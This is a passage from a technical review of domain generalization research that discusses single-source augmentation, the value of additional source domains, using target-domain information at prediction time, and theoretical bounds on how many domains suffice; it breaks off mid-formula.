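The first requirement explains why assigning examples to groups freely is risky. A free assignment can always put the images whose shape agrees with the label in one group and the rest in another, which makes even a stable feature look unstable. Dividing the images by date can do this only if the reliability of shape changed over time.

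The method worked well when $Z$ met the requirements. In a simulation where a spurious feature became less reliable over time, its accuracy in the worst test domain was 85.4% with time as $Z$, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true division, 57.3% for pooled training and 16.8% for environment inference. A harder test was to recognize smiling in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the misleading clue. Worst-domain accuracy was 47.6% with one recorded attribute as $Z$, no better than pooled training, but rose to 67.3% with seven attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". IRM with a division by gender reached 75.0%.

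A poor choice of $Z$ lowers accuracy. In a satellite task with training data from other continents and test data from Africa, accuracy was 66.1% with location as $Z$, 62.5% with climate variables, and 58.3% with pooled training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower result for climate than for location to the fact that climate helps to predict land cover directly, which breaks the first requirement. Timestamps and coordinates are often available when nobody has defined domains, so a dataset without domain labels may still contain much of the information that they would provide.

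### What replaces the missing domains when there is only one

Single-source domain generalization is harder still, because there is no second domain to recover. If the only source is the one where colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, the data contain no sign that colour is unstable, so the developer has to create the variation.

*Data augmentation* does this by adding altered copies of the training examples. Suppose the developer adds one copy of each digit with a randomly chosen colour. Colour is right 90% of the time in the originals and 50% in the copies, or 70% overall. Its log-odds fall to 0.85, below the 1.10 for shape, so pooled training on the enlarged dataset gives shape more weight and scores 75% on the target. This requires no second domain, but the developer must know that changing the colour doesn't change the correct label. In the colour-stable world, the same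 step would give some copies the wrong label.

*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) divides augmentation methods into three groups. Standard techniques such as mixup mainly improve robustness and accuracy on familiar data. Adversarial methods such as ADA create examples that are difficult for the current model, as if they came from fictitious target domains. Generative methods such as L2D produce new styles and are meant to preserve what the image shows. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* argues that the older methods cannot produce styles very different from the source, and uses a pretrained text-to-image model instead.

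Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAPT++*, combine the generative and adversarial approaches. They start with Stable Diffusion v1.5, which produces images from text descriptions, and proceed as follows:

1. Adjust the generator to produce varied, recognizable images of each class, and keep 32 per class as references.
2. Train a classifier on the one real source domain.
3. Adjust the generator so that its images increase the classifier's error, with a penalty that keeps it close to the reference images.
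4. Generate 16 images per class and train the classifier on them together with the real data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been eight rounds.

The penalty is necessary because the easiest way to make a classifier fail on "dog" is to produce something that is not a dog.

On PACS, Xu and colleagues trained on each domain in turn and tested on the other three. With ResNet-18, a small image network, average accuracy rose from 49.3% with ordinary training to 73.4% with their method. The improvement depended heavily on the source domain. Accuracy rose from 34.2% to 82.2% when the source was sketches, but only from 65.4% to 70.0% when it was art paintings. An earlier method, UDIM, had reached 80.5% when trained on art paintings.

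OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles, can be used to compare generated images with real domains. The figures are average accuracies with ResNet-50, a larger network.

| Real source domains | Ordinary training | PAPT++ |
|---|---|---|
| One | 54.5% | 65.4% |
| Three | 67.0% | 72.4% |

Adding generated images closed most of the gap between training on one real source domain and training on three. The images added about 11 points with one source and 5 with three, as expected if they partly duplicate what additional real domains provide. But the comparison does not isolate the benefit of having different domains, because three sources also contain more images than one.

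The generator is a source of outside data. It learned from a huge collection of captioned images, which plausibly included photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same objects. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* reports a test of the earlier version of the method. With sketches as the only real source, accuracy was 27.5%. Adding images generated from the plain request "a photo of a [class]" raised it to 66.9%, before any learned styles or adversarial steps were added. With art paintings as the source, the same images raised accuracy only from 58.6% to 59.2%. The generator apparently helped most when it supplied a kind of image that the source lacked. The problem is therefore "single-source" only in its labelled training data, because the generator's training data also shapes the final classifier.

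Xu and colleagues' theory identifies the main limitation. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of class $k$ in the target domain, and let $\mathcal{B}_k$ be the set of image distributions that the generator can produce for that class while staying close enough to the references. If no single loss exceeds $L_{\max}$, then the target risk satisfies

$$R_T(f) \;\le\; \sum_k \pi_k \max_{P\in\mathcal{B}_k} R_k(f;P) \;+\; L_{\max}\sum_k \pi_k\,\rho_k.$$

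(The original uses a supremum, which allows for a worst case that the generator can approach but not reach.) The first sum, which adversarial training tries to reduce, is the risk on the worst images that the generator can produce. In the second sum, $\rho_k$ bounds the distance between the target's images of class $k$ and the nearest distribution in $\mathcal{B}_k$. Training the classifier cannot reduce that distance, and a developer without target data cannot measure it.

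*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) reports an example of such a gap. The experiment used 20 realistic images per class and added generated images in other styles. Accuracy improved on several unseen styles but remained limited on "quickdraw", a domain of very simple line drawings, probably because the generator rarely produces such drawings. The requests to the generator also named the intended style, so the developer had to know what kind of target to expect.

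### When extra domains add nothing

An additional source domain is useful for comparison only if its data differ from those of the others. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of two random halves of one dataset, which follow the same distribution, so treating them as two domains adds no information. Similarly, images from ten hospitals with the same equipment, patient population and diagnostic habits would enlarge the sample, but comparing the hospitals would reveal almost nothing.

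Domains can also look very different and still fail to expose a spurious feature. Suppose the digits come from ten countries with different handwriting, paper and cameras, but colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in all of them. Colour then looks as stable as shape and predicts the label better, so a method that keeps stable, predictive features will keep colour. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a linear model with normally distributed data. If the spurious features have the same relation to the label in every domain, no amount of data is enough to identify the stable ones.

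Small differences between domains help in principle but require many examples. With $n$ images from each domain, the standard error of the difference in colour's reliability is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A difference of 10 percentage points is therefore two standard errors with 100 images per domain, while a difference of 1 point needs about 10,000 to reach the same level. Zhou, Li and colleagues find that the required sample in their model also grows with the inverse square of the difference between domains, provided that every spurious feature varies across them. In their simulations, a method correctly identified 20% of the stable features at first and 100% when that difference was six times as large.

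Their results on images are weaker evidence for the value of comparing domains. On a version of the coloured digits, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 61% when colour was equally reliable in every domain and 84% when its reliability differed strongly between domains. But pooled training, which doesn't use domain labels, improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from changes in the data that help any training method. Their tests on photographs have a similar problem, because the "high diversity" versions also have a weaker spurious correlation.

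An additional domain is most valuable when it resolves an ambiguity that the others leave. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives simulated examples with two input features. In each, two different choices of features looked stable across the first two domains, and a third domain ruled out one of them. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) likewise finds that varied domains can resolve an ambiguity that similar domains do not. Theorems about how many domains are enough therefore need assumptions about how the domains differ.

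Before collecting more data, developers can partly check whether their source domains differ enough to expose spurious features. Zhou, Li and colleagues suggest measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between domains, then taking the median over all features. If the median is small, they recommend looking for more varied domains instead of more examples from similar ones. The median could miss a single unstable feature among hundreds of stable ones, so developers should also look at the features that vary most. Neither check can detect a spurious feature that has been equally reliable in every source domain.

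## What a model may know about the target domain when it predicts

Comparing source domains cannot show how an unstable feature will behave in the target domain. Information about the target could, but domain generalization is supposed to exclude it. However, researchers mean different things by "no target data". Some mean only that they have no target labels, while others mean that the model receives nothing from the target except the one input it has to classify.

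### Five levels of access

Suppose a developer has trained a diagnostic model on X-rays from several hospitals and wants to use it at a new one.

| What the new hospital supplies | When | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Some X-rays with diagnoses | During training | Supervised domain adaptation, or transfer learning |
| X-rays without diagnoses | During training | Unsupervised domain adaptation |
| A batch of X-rays without diagnoses | At prediction time | Test-time adaptation, or marginal transfer learning |
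| A description, such as the scanner type or diagnostic guideline | At prediction time | Domain-informed prediction |
| Only the X-ray in question | At prediction time | Domain-agnostic prediction, the usual form of domain generalization |

*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a trained model to the unlabelled target inputs, often by training it a little further. *Marginal transfer learning* keeps the model's parameters fixed and supplies the distribution of the batch as an extra input. ("Marginal" refers to $P(X)$, the distribution of the inputs without their labels.) *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) compares this with in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Unlike the batch in marginal transfer learning, those examples have labels.

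The same paper places both approaches between domain adaptation and domain generalization, which it describes as "strictly test-agnostic". Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) instead define domain generalization as generalizing to a future problem "for which no labeled data are available", so a predictor that uses an unlabelled batch qualifies. This report's working definition excludes target data only from training, so it also allows a fixed predictor that takes a batch or a description as input. Test-time adaptation is a borderline case, because adjusting a model's parameters on target inputs is a form of training.

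The table is not a strict ranking by information. Five hundred unlabelled X-rays contain the same information whether the model receives them before or after training ends, but unsupervised domain adaptation typically requires a separate model for each target, while marginal transfer learning uses one model for all of them. Either a batch or a description can be more informative, depending on how the domains differ. A batch could reveal a badly calibrated scanner that nobody thought to describe. If two hospitals have identical scanners and patients but different diagnostic criteria, unlabelled images will not reveal the difference, although one sentence about the guideline in use might.

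### The 2011 formulation used the target's inputs

The first formulation of domain generalization gave the predictor an unlabelled batch from the target domain. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) wanted to automate the sorting of blood cells measured by flow cytometry. Experts do this by plotting all of a patient's cells on two axes at a time and drawing lines or polygons around the cells they want. They know, for example, that lymphocytes tend to have low values of an attribute called side scatter, but what counts as "low" depends on the values of the patient's other cells.

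A simplified example shows why the whole sample matters. Suppose lymphocytes cluster around a reading of 3 and other cells around 5 in one patient, but around 5 and 7 in a second patient. A cell with a reading of 5 is then a lymphocyte only in the second patient. The reading alone is not enough to classify the cell, but the patient's unlabelled sample shows whether it belongs to the lower or the upper cluster.

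Blanchard and colleagues therefore used a predictor of the form $f(\hat P_T, x)$, where $x$ is one cell and $\hat P_T$ is the observed distribution of all the new patient's cells. Their method makes a weighted vote over the training cells:

$$\hat f(\hat P_T, x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, y_{ij}\; k_P(\hat P_i, \hat P_T)\; k_X(x_{ij}, x).$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the label of cell $j$ from training patient $i$, either $+1$ or $-1$. Training sets the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, most of which are zero. The function $k_X$ measures how similar two cells are, and $k_P$ measures how similar two patients' distributions are. A training cell has more influence if it both resembles the new cell and comes from a patient whose sample resembles the new patient's. Setting $k_P$ to 1 for every pair of patients turns the method into pooled training.

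This approach loses nothing by lacking target labels if the input distribution of a domain determines how its labels depend on its inputs, so that $P(Y\mid X)$ is a function of $P(X)$. The best predictor of this form then matches the best possible classifier for almost every new domain. Blanchard and colleagues say that their application implicitly assumes this condition, since the expert labels cells by looking only at their distribution. The two hospitals with identical images and different criteria do not meet this condition.

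The first experiment showed very little benefit. Blanchard and colleagues trained on 1,000 cells from each of 10 patients and tested on 25 others. Their method misclassified 2.29% of the test patients' cells, compared with 2.32% for pooled training, which already made so few errors that there was little room to improve. Two methods that kept the training patients partly separate, but could not adapt to a new patient, had error rates of 2.36% and 2.64%. A longer study, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), used data from 30 people and found that the adaptive method's error rate fell as the number of training patients rose from 5 to 20.

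Most later researchers stopped giving the predictor the target's input distribution, but the change is easy to miss because they kept the name "domain generalization." *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) lists the 2013 paper that named the field among the works whose predictor takes that distribution as an input. The surveys by Wang and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues instead define the goal as learning a function from the input alone to the label. Zhu and colleagues connect this change to the field's move into computer vision, where researchers often regard an image's style as irrelevant to its class or even misleading.

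### The best achievable error with no, partial and full information

Zhu and colleagues want to restore the original idea, and they calculate how much a predictor can gain from domain information. Let $D$ be the domain and $M$ the information about it that the model receives, such as a batch or a description. They assume that $M$ matters only as a clue to $D$, so someone who already knew the domain exactly would learn nothing more from $M$ about its inputs and labels. Three kinds of predictor then have three lowest achievable error rates:

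$$\underbrace{R^*_{\text{none}}}_{f(x)} \;\ge\; \underbrace{R^*_{\text{partial}}}_{f(x,m)} \;\ge\; \underbrace{R^*_{\text{full}}}_{f(x,d)}.$$

The order holds because a predictor can always ignore extra information. All three rates are averages over new domains drawn in the same way as the source domains. In practice nobody has full knowledge of a new domain, so $R^*_{\text{full}}$ is a limit. Zhu and colleagues describe it as the goal of domain adaptation, which focuses on one target, whereas domain generalization in the original sense aims for $R^*_{\text{partial}}$.

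Domain information can lower the minimum possible average error only if it is available at prediction time. IRM uses domain labels during training, but its trained predictor takes only $x$ as input. The labels may help IRM find a better function of $x$ from limited data, but no function of $x$ can have an average error below $R^*_{\text{none}}$.

How far it can fall depends on how often the information changes the best answer, and how clear-cut the new answer is. Let $\gamma(x,m)$ be the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given the input and the domain information. If $f^*_{\text{none}}$ and $f^*_{\text{partial}}$ are the best predictors without and with $M$, then

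$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f^*_{\text{none}}(X)\ne f^*_{\text{partial}}(X,M)\}\big] \;\le\; R^*_{\text{none}}-R^*_{\text{partial}} \;\le\; \Pr\big(f^*_{\text{none}}(X)\ne f^*_{\text{partial}}(X,M)\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the two predictors disagree and 0 otherwise. Using $M$ can improve accuracy only where they disagree. There, it replaces a label that is at best the second most likely with the most likely one, which raises the probability of being right by at least $\gamma(x,m)$. With only two labels, the increase is exactly $\gamma(x,m)$.

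Zhu and colleagues prove matching bounds for the gap between partial and full information, using the margin between labels when the domain is known. Blanchard and colleagues (2021) had shown only that this gap is never negative and that it is zero under a certain condition.

### A guaranteed gain under posterior drift

A simpler guarantee applies when the best label really does vary between domains. It uses two quantities:

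- $\gamma$ is a minimum margin. For every input and every value of $M$, the most likely label leads the second by at least $\gamma$.
- $\epsilon$ is a minimum rate of disagreement. Take a random input, then draw two values of $M$ independently from those that could accompany it. The best labels for the two values differ with probability at least $\epsilon$.

Under these conditions,

$$R^*_{\text{none}} - R^*_{\text{partial}} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}.$$

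Suppose two domains are equally common, and a given input has label 1 with probability 0.9 in domain A and 0.1 in domain B. Without domain information, the probability of label 1 is 0.5, so any answer is wrong half the time. A predictor that is given the domain answers 1 in A and 0 in B and is wrong 10% of the time, so the gain is 0.4. The margin is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, and two independent draws come from different domains half the time, so $\epsilon=0.5$. The bound guarantees a gain of at least $0.8\times0.5/2=0.2$, which is half the actual gain.

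The bound is closer to the actual gain when few domains differ from the majority. If 90% of domains are like A and 10% are like B, always answering 1 gives an error of 0.18, and knowing the domain reduces it to 0.10, a gain of 0.08. The bound is 0.072.

Imperfect information about the target domain can reduce the average error, but by less than certain knowledge does. In the earlier example of two equally common domains, a description might name the right one 80% of the time. When it names A, the probability of label 1 is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$, so the best predictor has an error of 0.26, compared with 0.50 without the description and 0.10 with certain knowledge. But in the one case in five where the description is wrong, the predictor errs 90% of the time, far more often than if it had no description. A developer who cares about the worst hospital rather than the average one may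 not want to accept that risk.

The guarantee also covers only the best possible predictors, not those that training finds from a finite sample. It requires a minimum margin at every input, so a single input with two equally likely labels makes $\gamma$ zero and the guarantee empty. The earlier bounds average over inputs and still apply in that case.

### When one classifier is best in every domain

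Domain information cannot lower the best achievable error if the same function of $x$ is already optimal everywhere. Zhu and colleagues call this condition a *universal Bayes classifier* (a Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible error):

$$f^*_{\text{none}}(x)=f^*_{\text{partial}}(x,m)=f^*_{\text{full}}(x,d)\quad\text{for all } x, m, d.$$

Covariate shift guarantees this condition, but the condition can also hold without it. The two source domains of the coloured digits satisfy it even though their probabilities differ, but it fails once the target domain is added. The condition also holds when domains have no inputs in common, because a sufficiently flexible classifier can then identify the domain from the input and apply the right rule.

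A less flexible classifier may still benefit from being given the domain. In Zhu and colleagues' example, with hospitals added here for illustration, readings at hospital A lie between 0 and 2, and those above 1 indicate disease. At hospital B they lie between 4 and 6, and those above 5 indicate disease. A flexible function of the reading can classify every patient correctly, but a classifier with a single threshold can't. If the threshold is 1, it labels every patient at B diseased and misclassifies half of them, so its error is 25% when each hospital has the same number of patients. If the classifier is also given the hospital, it can use a different threshold for each, and its error falls to zero.

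PACS, which has little or no posterior drift, is a realistic test of this idea. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to turn a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch", into a vector. They gave this vector to their linear classifier along with the features from the pretrained image model.

| Pretrained model | Pooled training | With a description of the style |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 95.0% | 95.4% |
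| CLIP, large | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4% | 96.2% |

The description helped the small models more than the large ones, as the theory predicts if larger models provide features that let a single linear rule work across styles. A medium-sized DINOv3 model was an exception. Its average accuracy rose by 2.7 points, more than the small version's, almost entirely because its accuracy on held-out photos rose from 79.6% to 90.8%.

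### Annotators who disagree

The theory predicts larger gains when people label the same input differently. Zhu and colleagues tested this on sentences that annotators had rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, with each annotator treated as a domain. Of the five people who rated "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life", two chose "very positive", two "somewhat positive" and one "very negative". A model given only the sentence can match at most two of these five ratings.

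Zhu and colleagues' method, domain-informed ERM, differs from pooled training only in that the model also receives $M$. Here $M$ is a text profile of the annotator with twelve attributes, including age, race, region, income, education and politics. All the methods below use BERT as the language model.

| Method | Domain information during training | Domain information at prediction time | Test accuracy |
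|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | None | None | 49.1% |
| IRM | Domain labels | None | 48.1% |
| GroupDRO, which trains for the worst domain | Domain labels | None | 49.1% |
| CORAL, which aligns feature statistics between domains | Domain labels | None | 48.4% |
| D3G | Domain labels and profiles | Profile | 54.2% |
| Domain-informed ERM | Profiles | Profile | 90.5% |

D3G trains a separate output layer for each source domain and uses the profile to weight each layer's prediction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this works poorly when there are many domains with little data in each. That fits this dataset, which has about 41 labels per annotator.

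The 41-point improvement over pooled training is not clear evidence of domain generalization, because the test annotators had also labeled training data. Zhu and colleagues report that 1,481 annotators supplied the training labels and 878 the test labels. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who used the same data in *You Are What You Annotate*, count 1,481 annotators in the whole dataset and state that the same people appear in training and test. All 878 test annotators must therefore have supplied training labels. The test sentences were new and came from a different source, but the model had already seen the domains, as Zhu and colleagues define them, in training. Their appendix does not mention this overlap or report a test on new annotators.

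The overlap matters because a profile with twelve attributes may single out one person among 1,481. The model could then learn the habits of individual annotators instead of how, say, age or politics relates to ratings, and only the latter would help it predict a stranger's ratings. In an additional experiment with a frozen language model, adding the profile raised the accuracy of a linear classifier only from 45.9% to 46.4%, but that of a small neural network from 55.1% to 78.5%. A linear classifier can use the profile only to raise or lower every rating, whatever the sentence. The network evidently learned how annotators react to particular kinds of sentence, but it could have learned this about groups or about individuals.

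Deng and colleagues did test new annotators, using a different method. They gave the model a learned vector for each annotator's identity, another summarizing the labels the annotator had given other sentences, or both. The figures are for BERT on the same sentiment data.

| Information given to the model | Same annotators in training and test | Different annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 47.1% | 43.9% |
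| Sentence and identity vector | 60.2% | 40.8% |
| Sentence and label-summary vector | 62.9% | 37.0% |
| Sentence and both vectors | 64.6% | 37.9% |

The identity vectors raised accuracy by 13 to 18 points for annotators the model had already seen, but lowered it by 3 to 7 points for new ones. On four other datasets with many annotators, the vectors gave essentially no benefit for new annotators, although the losses were under 2 points. These results are a reason for caution about whether the 90.5% would hold for new annotators, but they don't predict how it would change, because the model cannot have learned an identity vector for someone it hasn't seen, whereas that person's age and politics have the same meaning as anyone else's.

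Zhu and colleagues compare their result with the 64.6%, which also comes from familiar annotators. Their advantage must come from how the models learned, not from extra information in the profiles, because knowing exactly who an annotator is should be at least as useful as knowing a profile. Zhu and colleagues trained for 10 passes over the data, while Deng and colleagues trained for 3 with a lower learning rate. Profiles also let a model apply what it learns about one person to similar people.

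### Reviewers the model has never seen

The Amazon reviews in WILDS provide a proper test on new domains. The task is to predict a review's star rating from its text, and each reviewer is a domain, since one person's four-star review may read like another's five-star review. Zhu and colleagues trained on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and tested on 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others. To predict each rating, the model received the review and 20 more by the same person, without their ratings. These 20 reviews were an unlabelled sample from the target domain, as in the 2011 formulation.

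| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 72.2% ± 1.1 | 55.1% ± 0.8 |
| D3G | 71.8% ± 0.1 | 54.7% ± 0.0 |
| Domain-informed ERM | 73.4% ± 0.1 | 56.4% ± 0.8 |

The average gain of 1.2 points is about as large as the stated uncertainty in the pooled result, which comes from only three runs. Experiments with frozen language models make a real benefit more plausible, since adding the reviewer's other texts raised average accuracy in all four direct comparisons, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points. The benefit is small, perhaps because reviewers' writing reveals little about how generously they rate, or because the model failed to use the information it contains. Twenty reviews *with* their star ratings would probably be more informative, but they would turn the problem into one with labelled target data.

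Other evidence on unlabelled target data is also mixed. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sagawa and colleagues in which methods using unlabelled data often failed to beat strong pooled training across ten varied datasets.

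## Which unseen domains count, and how many source domains are enough

The goal of "working on unseen domains" is incomplete until someone specifies which unseen domains count and whether to judge by average performance, worst-case performance or something in between. Those choices determine what a set of source domains can guarantee and how many source domains a developer needs.

### Why source data alone guarantee nothing

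Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training image. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare two rules that fit such data perfectly. The first always gives the right animal. The second does so when the pixel is red but swaps "cat" and "dog" when it is yellow, so it is wrong on every image with a yellow pixel. No number of training images can separate the two rules, because the pixel is red in all of them.

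Extra source domains do not help if the pixel is red in all of them. More generally, for any classifier and any collection of source domains, there is a possible target domain with new inputs that the classifier always mislabels. Ben-David and colleagues proved impossibility theorems of this kind in 2010. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption that links the sources to the target.

Some definitions leave that assumption out. Sarafraz, Behnamnia and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptation and Generalization on Functional Medical Images*, define domain generalization as minimizing the error on the worst target domain, where the target may have any distribution at all:

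$$\min_f \max_{T} R_T(f).$$

Taken literally, this objective cannot distinguish between classifiers. Each one is always wrong on some conceivable domain, so they all have a maximum error of 100%. A usable objective has to limit the possible target domains or account for how likely they are.

### Four objectives

**Average risk.** One option is to assume a *meta-distribution* $\mathcal{Q}$, a distribution from which both the source domains and the target domain are random draws. A hospital network might regard its hospitals as a random sample of all hospitals, for example. The developer then minimizes the risk on an average domain:

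$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\mathcal{Q}}\,[R_D(f)].$$

For a predictor that sees only the input, the average risk across domains equals the risk on a single mixture of all possible domains, which pooled training tries to minimize. But extra examples from familiar domains are a poor substitute for new domains. In their survey, Wang and colleagues present a bound by Blanchard and colleagues on the error in estimating average risk, for predictors that also receive the target's input distribution. One part of the bound shrinks as each source domain supplies more examples. Another part shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of source domains, so halving it takes four times as many domains.

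**Worst-case risk.** The usual formulation of OOD generalization, which Arjovsky and colleagues use, replaces the meta-distribution with a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments in which the model might have to work:

$$\min_f \; \max_{D\in\mathcal{E}} R_D(f).$$

Judging a classifier by its maximum risk over a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ avoids specifying how likely each environment is, but the result depends heavily on which environments are in the set. If $\mathcal{E}$ contains only the source domains, the developer can estimate the maximum from the training data, but the guarantee does not cover unseen domains. If $\mathcal{E}$ is very broad, one far-fetched environment can determine which classifier has the lowest maximum risk.

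**Low risk on most domains.** A compromise, which Eastwood and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to require good performance on a large share of domains:

$$\Pr_{D\sim\mathcal{Q}}\,[R_D(f)\le\tau]\;\ge\;1-\gamma.$$

With $\tau=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.05$, for instance, the error may exceed 30% on at most one domain in twenty. Eastwood and colleagues fix $\gamma$ and look for the classifier with the lowest $\tau$.

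**Mixtures of the sources.** The last option is to assume that the target is a mixture of the source domains in unknown proportions. As in subpopulation shift, the target risk then cannot exceed the largest source risk.

Albuquerque and colleagues extended this idea to targets that are only close to a mixture. They assume covariate shift, and their bound uses a distance between domains that is small when classifiers of the permitted kind cannot tell the two sets of inputs apart. Let $\pi_i^*$ be the weights of the mixture nearest to the target, $g$ the distance from the target to that mixture, and $w$ the largest distance between any two mixtures of the sources. Then

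$$R_T(f)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i^*R_i(f)\;+\;\frac{g+w}{2}\;+\;\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that any single permitted classifier has on the target and the nearest mixture together.

This bound is loose even when the target is exactly a mixture of the sources. In that case $g=0$ and the target risk equals the first sum, so the terms $w/2$ and $\lambda$ are unnecessary. The bound also doesn't determine whether another source domain would help, because a new source can lower $g$ by bringing some mixture closer to the target, but it can also increase $w$. A developer without target data cannot measure $g$ or $\lambda$. For sketches in PACS, $g$ is probably close to its maximum, because a classifier can easily tell sketches from any mixture of photos, paintings and cartoons.

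### When the objectives disagree

The choice of objective can change which classifier is best. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives an example with two classifiers. One, called "steady" here, errs 30% of the time in every domain. The other, called "uneven", makes no errors in half the domains and errs 50% of the time in the rest.

| Measure | Steady classifier | Uneven classifier |
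|---|---|---|
| Average error | 30% | 25% |
| Error on the worst domain | 30% | 50% |
| Share of domains with at most 30% error | 100% | 50% |

Pooled training selects the uneven classifier because its average error is lower, whereas a worst-case objective selects the steady one. If there are only two labels, the uneven classifier is no better than random guessing in half the domains. An average can hide even worse failures. Dwork and colleagues point out that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and a wrong prediction every time in the remaining quarter.

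But the worst-case objective is not always more sensible. Suppose the uneven classifier failed in only 1% of domains. Its average error would be 0.5% and its worst-case error 50%, so the worst-case objective would still select a classifier that errs 30% of the time everywhere. An objective that requires low error on 95% of domains would select the uneven classifier, which has zero error on 99% of them. The right choice depends on how much harm a failure in one domain does and whether users there could detect it.

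### How many randomly chosen domains are enough

As a starting point, suppose a classifier fails, meaning that its error exceeds $\tau$, in a share $\gamma$ of all domains. The probability that it fails in none of $N$ randomly chosen source domains is $(1-\gamma)^N$. If it fails in 10% of all domains, the probability of seeing no failure is 73% with three source domains and drops below 5% only with 29 or more.

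That calculation applies to one classifier fixed in advance. Training searches through many classifiers for one that does well on the sources, so a bad one is more likely to pass by luck. The number of domains needed therefore depends on how many different patterns of success and failure the available classifiers can produce.

A standard measure of such variety for individual examples in learning theory is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of classifiers can *shatter*. A class shatters a set if, for every possible way of labelling the inputs, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. For example, the class of classifiers that output 1 when a reading is above some threshold and 0 otherwise has a VC dimension of one. These classifiers can give a single reading either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the lower of two different readings and 0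 to the higher. The number of examples needed to learn from a single distribution grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

Dwork and colleagues apply the same idea to whole domains:

1. Choose an error threshold $\tau$, such as 30%, and a margin $\alpha$, such as 5 percentage points.
2. Count a classifier as good in a domain if its error there is below $\tau-\alpha$ (25%), and as bad if its error is above $\tau$ (30%).
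3. Take a set of domains. The class shatters the set if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some classifier is good in every domain of the first group and bad in every domain of the second.
4. The *domain shattering dimension*, written $G$ here, is the size of the largest set of domains that the class can shatter.

A class of classifiers shatters three hospitals if, for each of the eight possible subsets of them, it contains a classifier that is good at the hospitals in that subset and bad at the rest. Good results at two of the hospitals then give no assurance about the third, because the class contains a classifier that is good at those two and bad at the third.

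Their main theorem assumes that some classifier in the class is good in every domain that the meta-distribution can produce. The domains need not be related in any other way. The training procedure estimates each classifier's error on each source domain, then selects the classifier whose worst source error is lowest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this classifier's error exceeds $\tau$ in at most a share

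$$O\!\left(\frac{G\,\log^2 N+\log(1/\delta)}{N}\right)$$

of new domains. The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out a constant factor. For a fixed $\delta$, keeping the share of failures below $\gamma$ therefore takes about $G/\gamma$ source domains, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

They also prove that no method can do much better in general. The lower bound uses a slightly stricter error threshold and adds a few specially constructed domains to the family. An addition of this kind is necessary because some families can be much easier. For example, if no two domains share any inputs, a learner who knows the family can choose the best classifier for every domain before seeing any data.

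If $G=5$ and a developer accepts failure in 10% of domains, the formula gives on the order of 50 source domains, while PACS has three. The theorem does not apply to PACS in any case, because photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches are not a random sample from a population of styles. It fits the Amazon reviews in WILDS better, because the 1,252 reviewers in the training data plausibly resemble a sample from a larger population.

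The number of kinds of domain matters, not the total number of domains. Suppose a thousand hospitals fall into five groups, and every classifier has nearly the same error at all hospitals in a group. A class of classifiers cannot shatter two hospitals from the same group, because no classifier has low error at one and high error at the other, so $G$ is at most five. If all the domains are as similar as hospitals within a group, $G$ is at most one.

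The VC dimension $d$ also limits $G$. Dwork and colleagues prove that

$$G = O\big(d\,\log(1/\alpha)\big),$$

and that some classes reach this limit, up to a constant. If a class has a finite VC dimension, a developer can thus learn across domains as well as within one, given enough domains and one classifier that works in all of them. The limit grows as the margin shrinks, because a smaller margin lets the class shatter domains whose errors differ only slightly. Their construction shows that threshold classifiers, whose VC dimension is one, can shatter four domains when the margin is 1 percentage point and seven when it is 0.1 points.

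Developers will find the theory hard to use, mainly because $G$ is hard to compute. $G$ depends on the family of possible domains, most of which the developer has never seen. The theory gives a reason to prefer many varied domains, but developers can't use it to decide how many are enough for a particular dataset.

### An experiment with one to six source domains

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, study average risk instead. They bound the gap between a classifier's expected error on a new domain and its average error on the training data. Rademacher complexity measures how closely a class of classifiers can fit random labels, and their bound applies this measure both to examples and to whole domains. It also includes a term for the luck involved in drawing $N$ source domains,

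$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{N\,I^2K}}\right),$$

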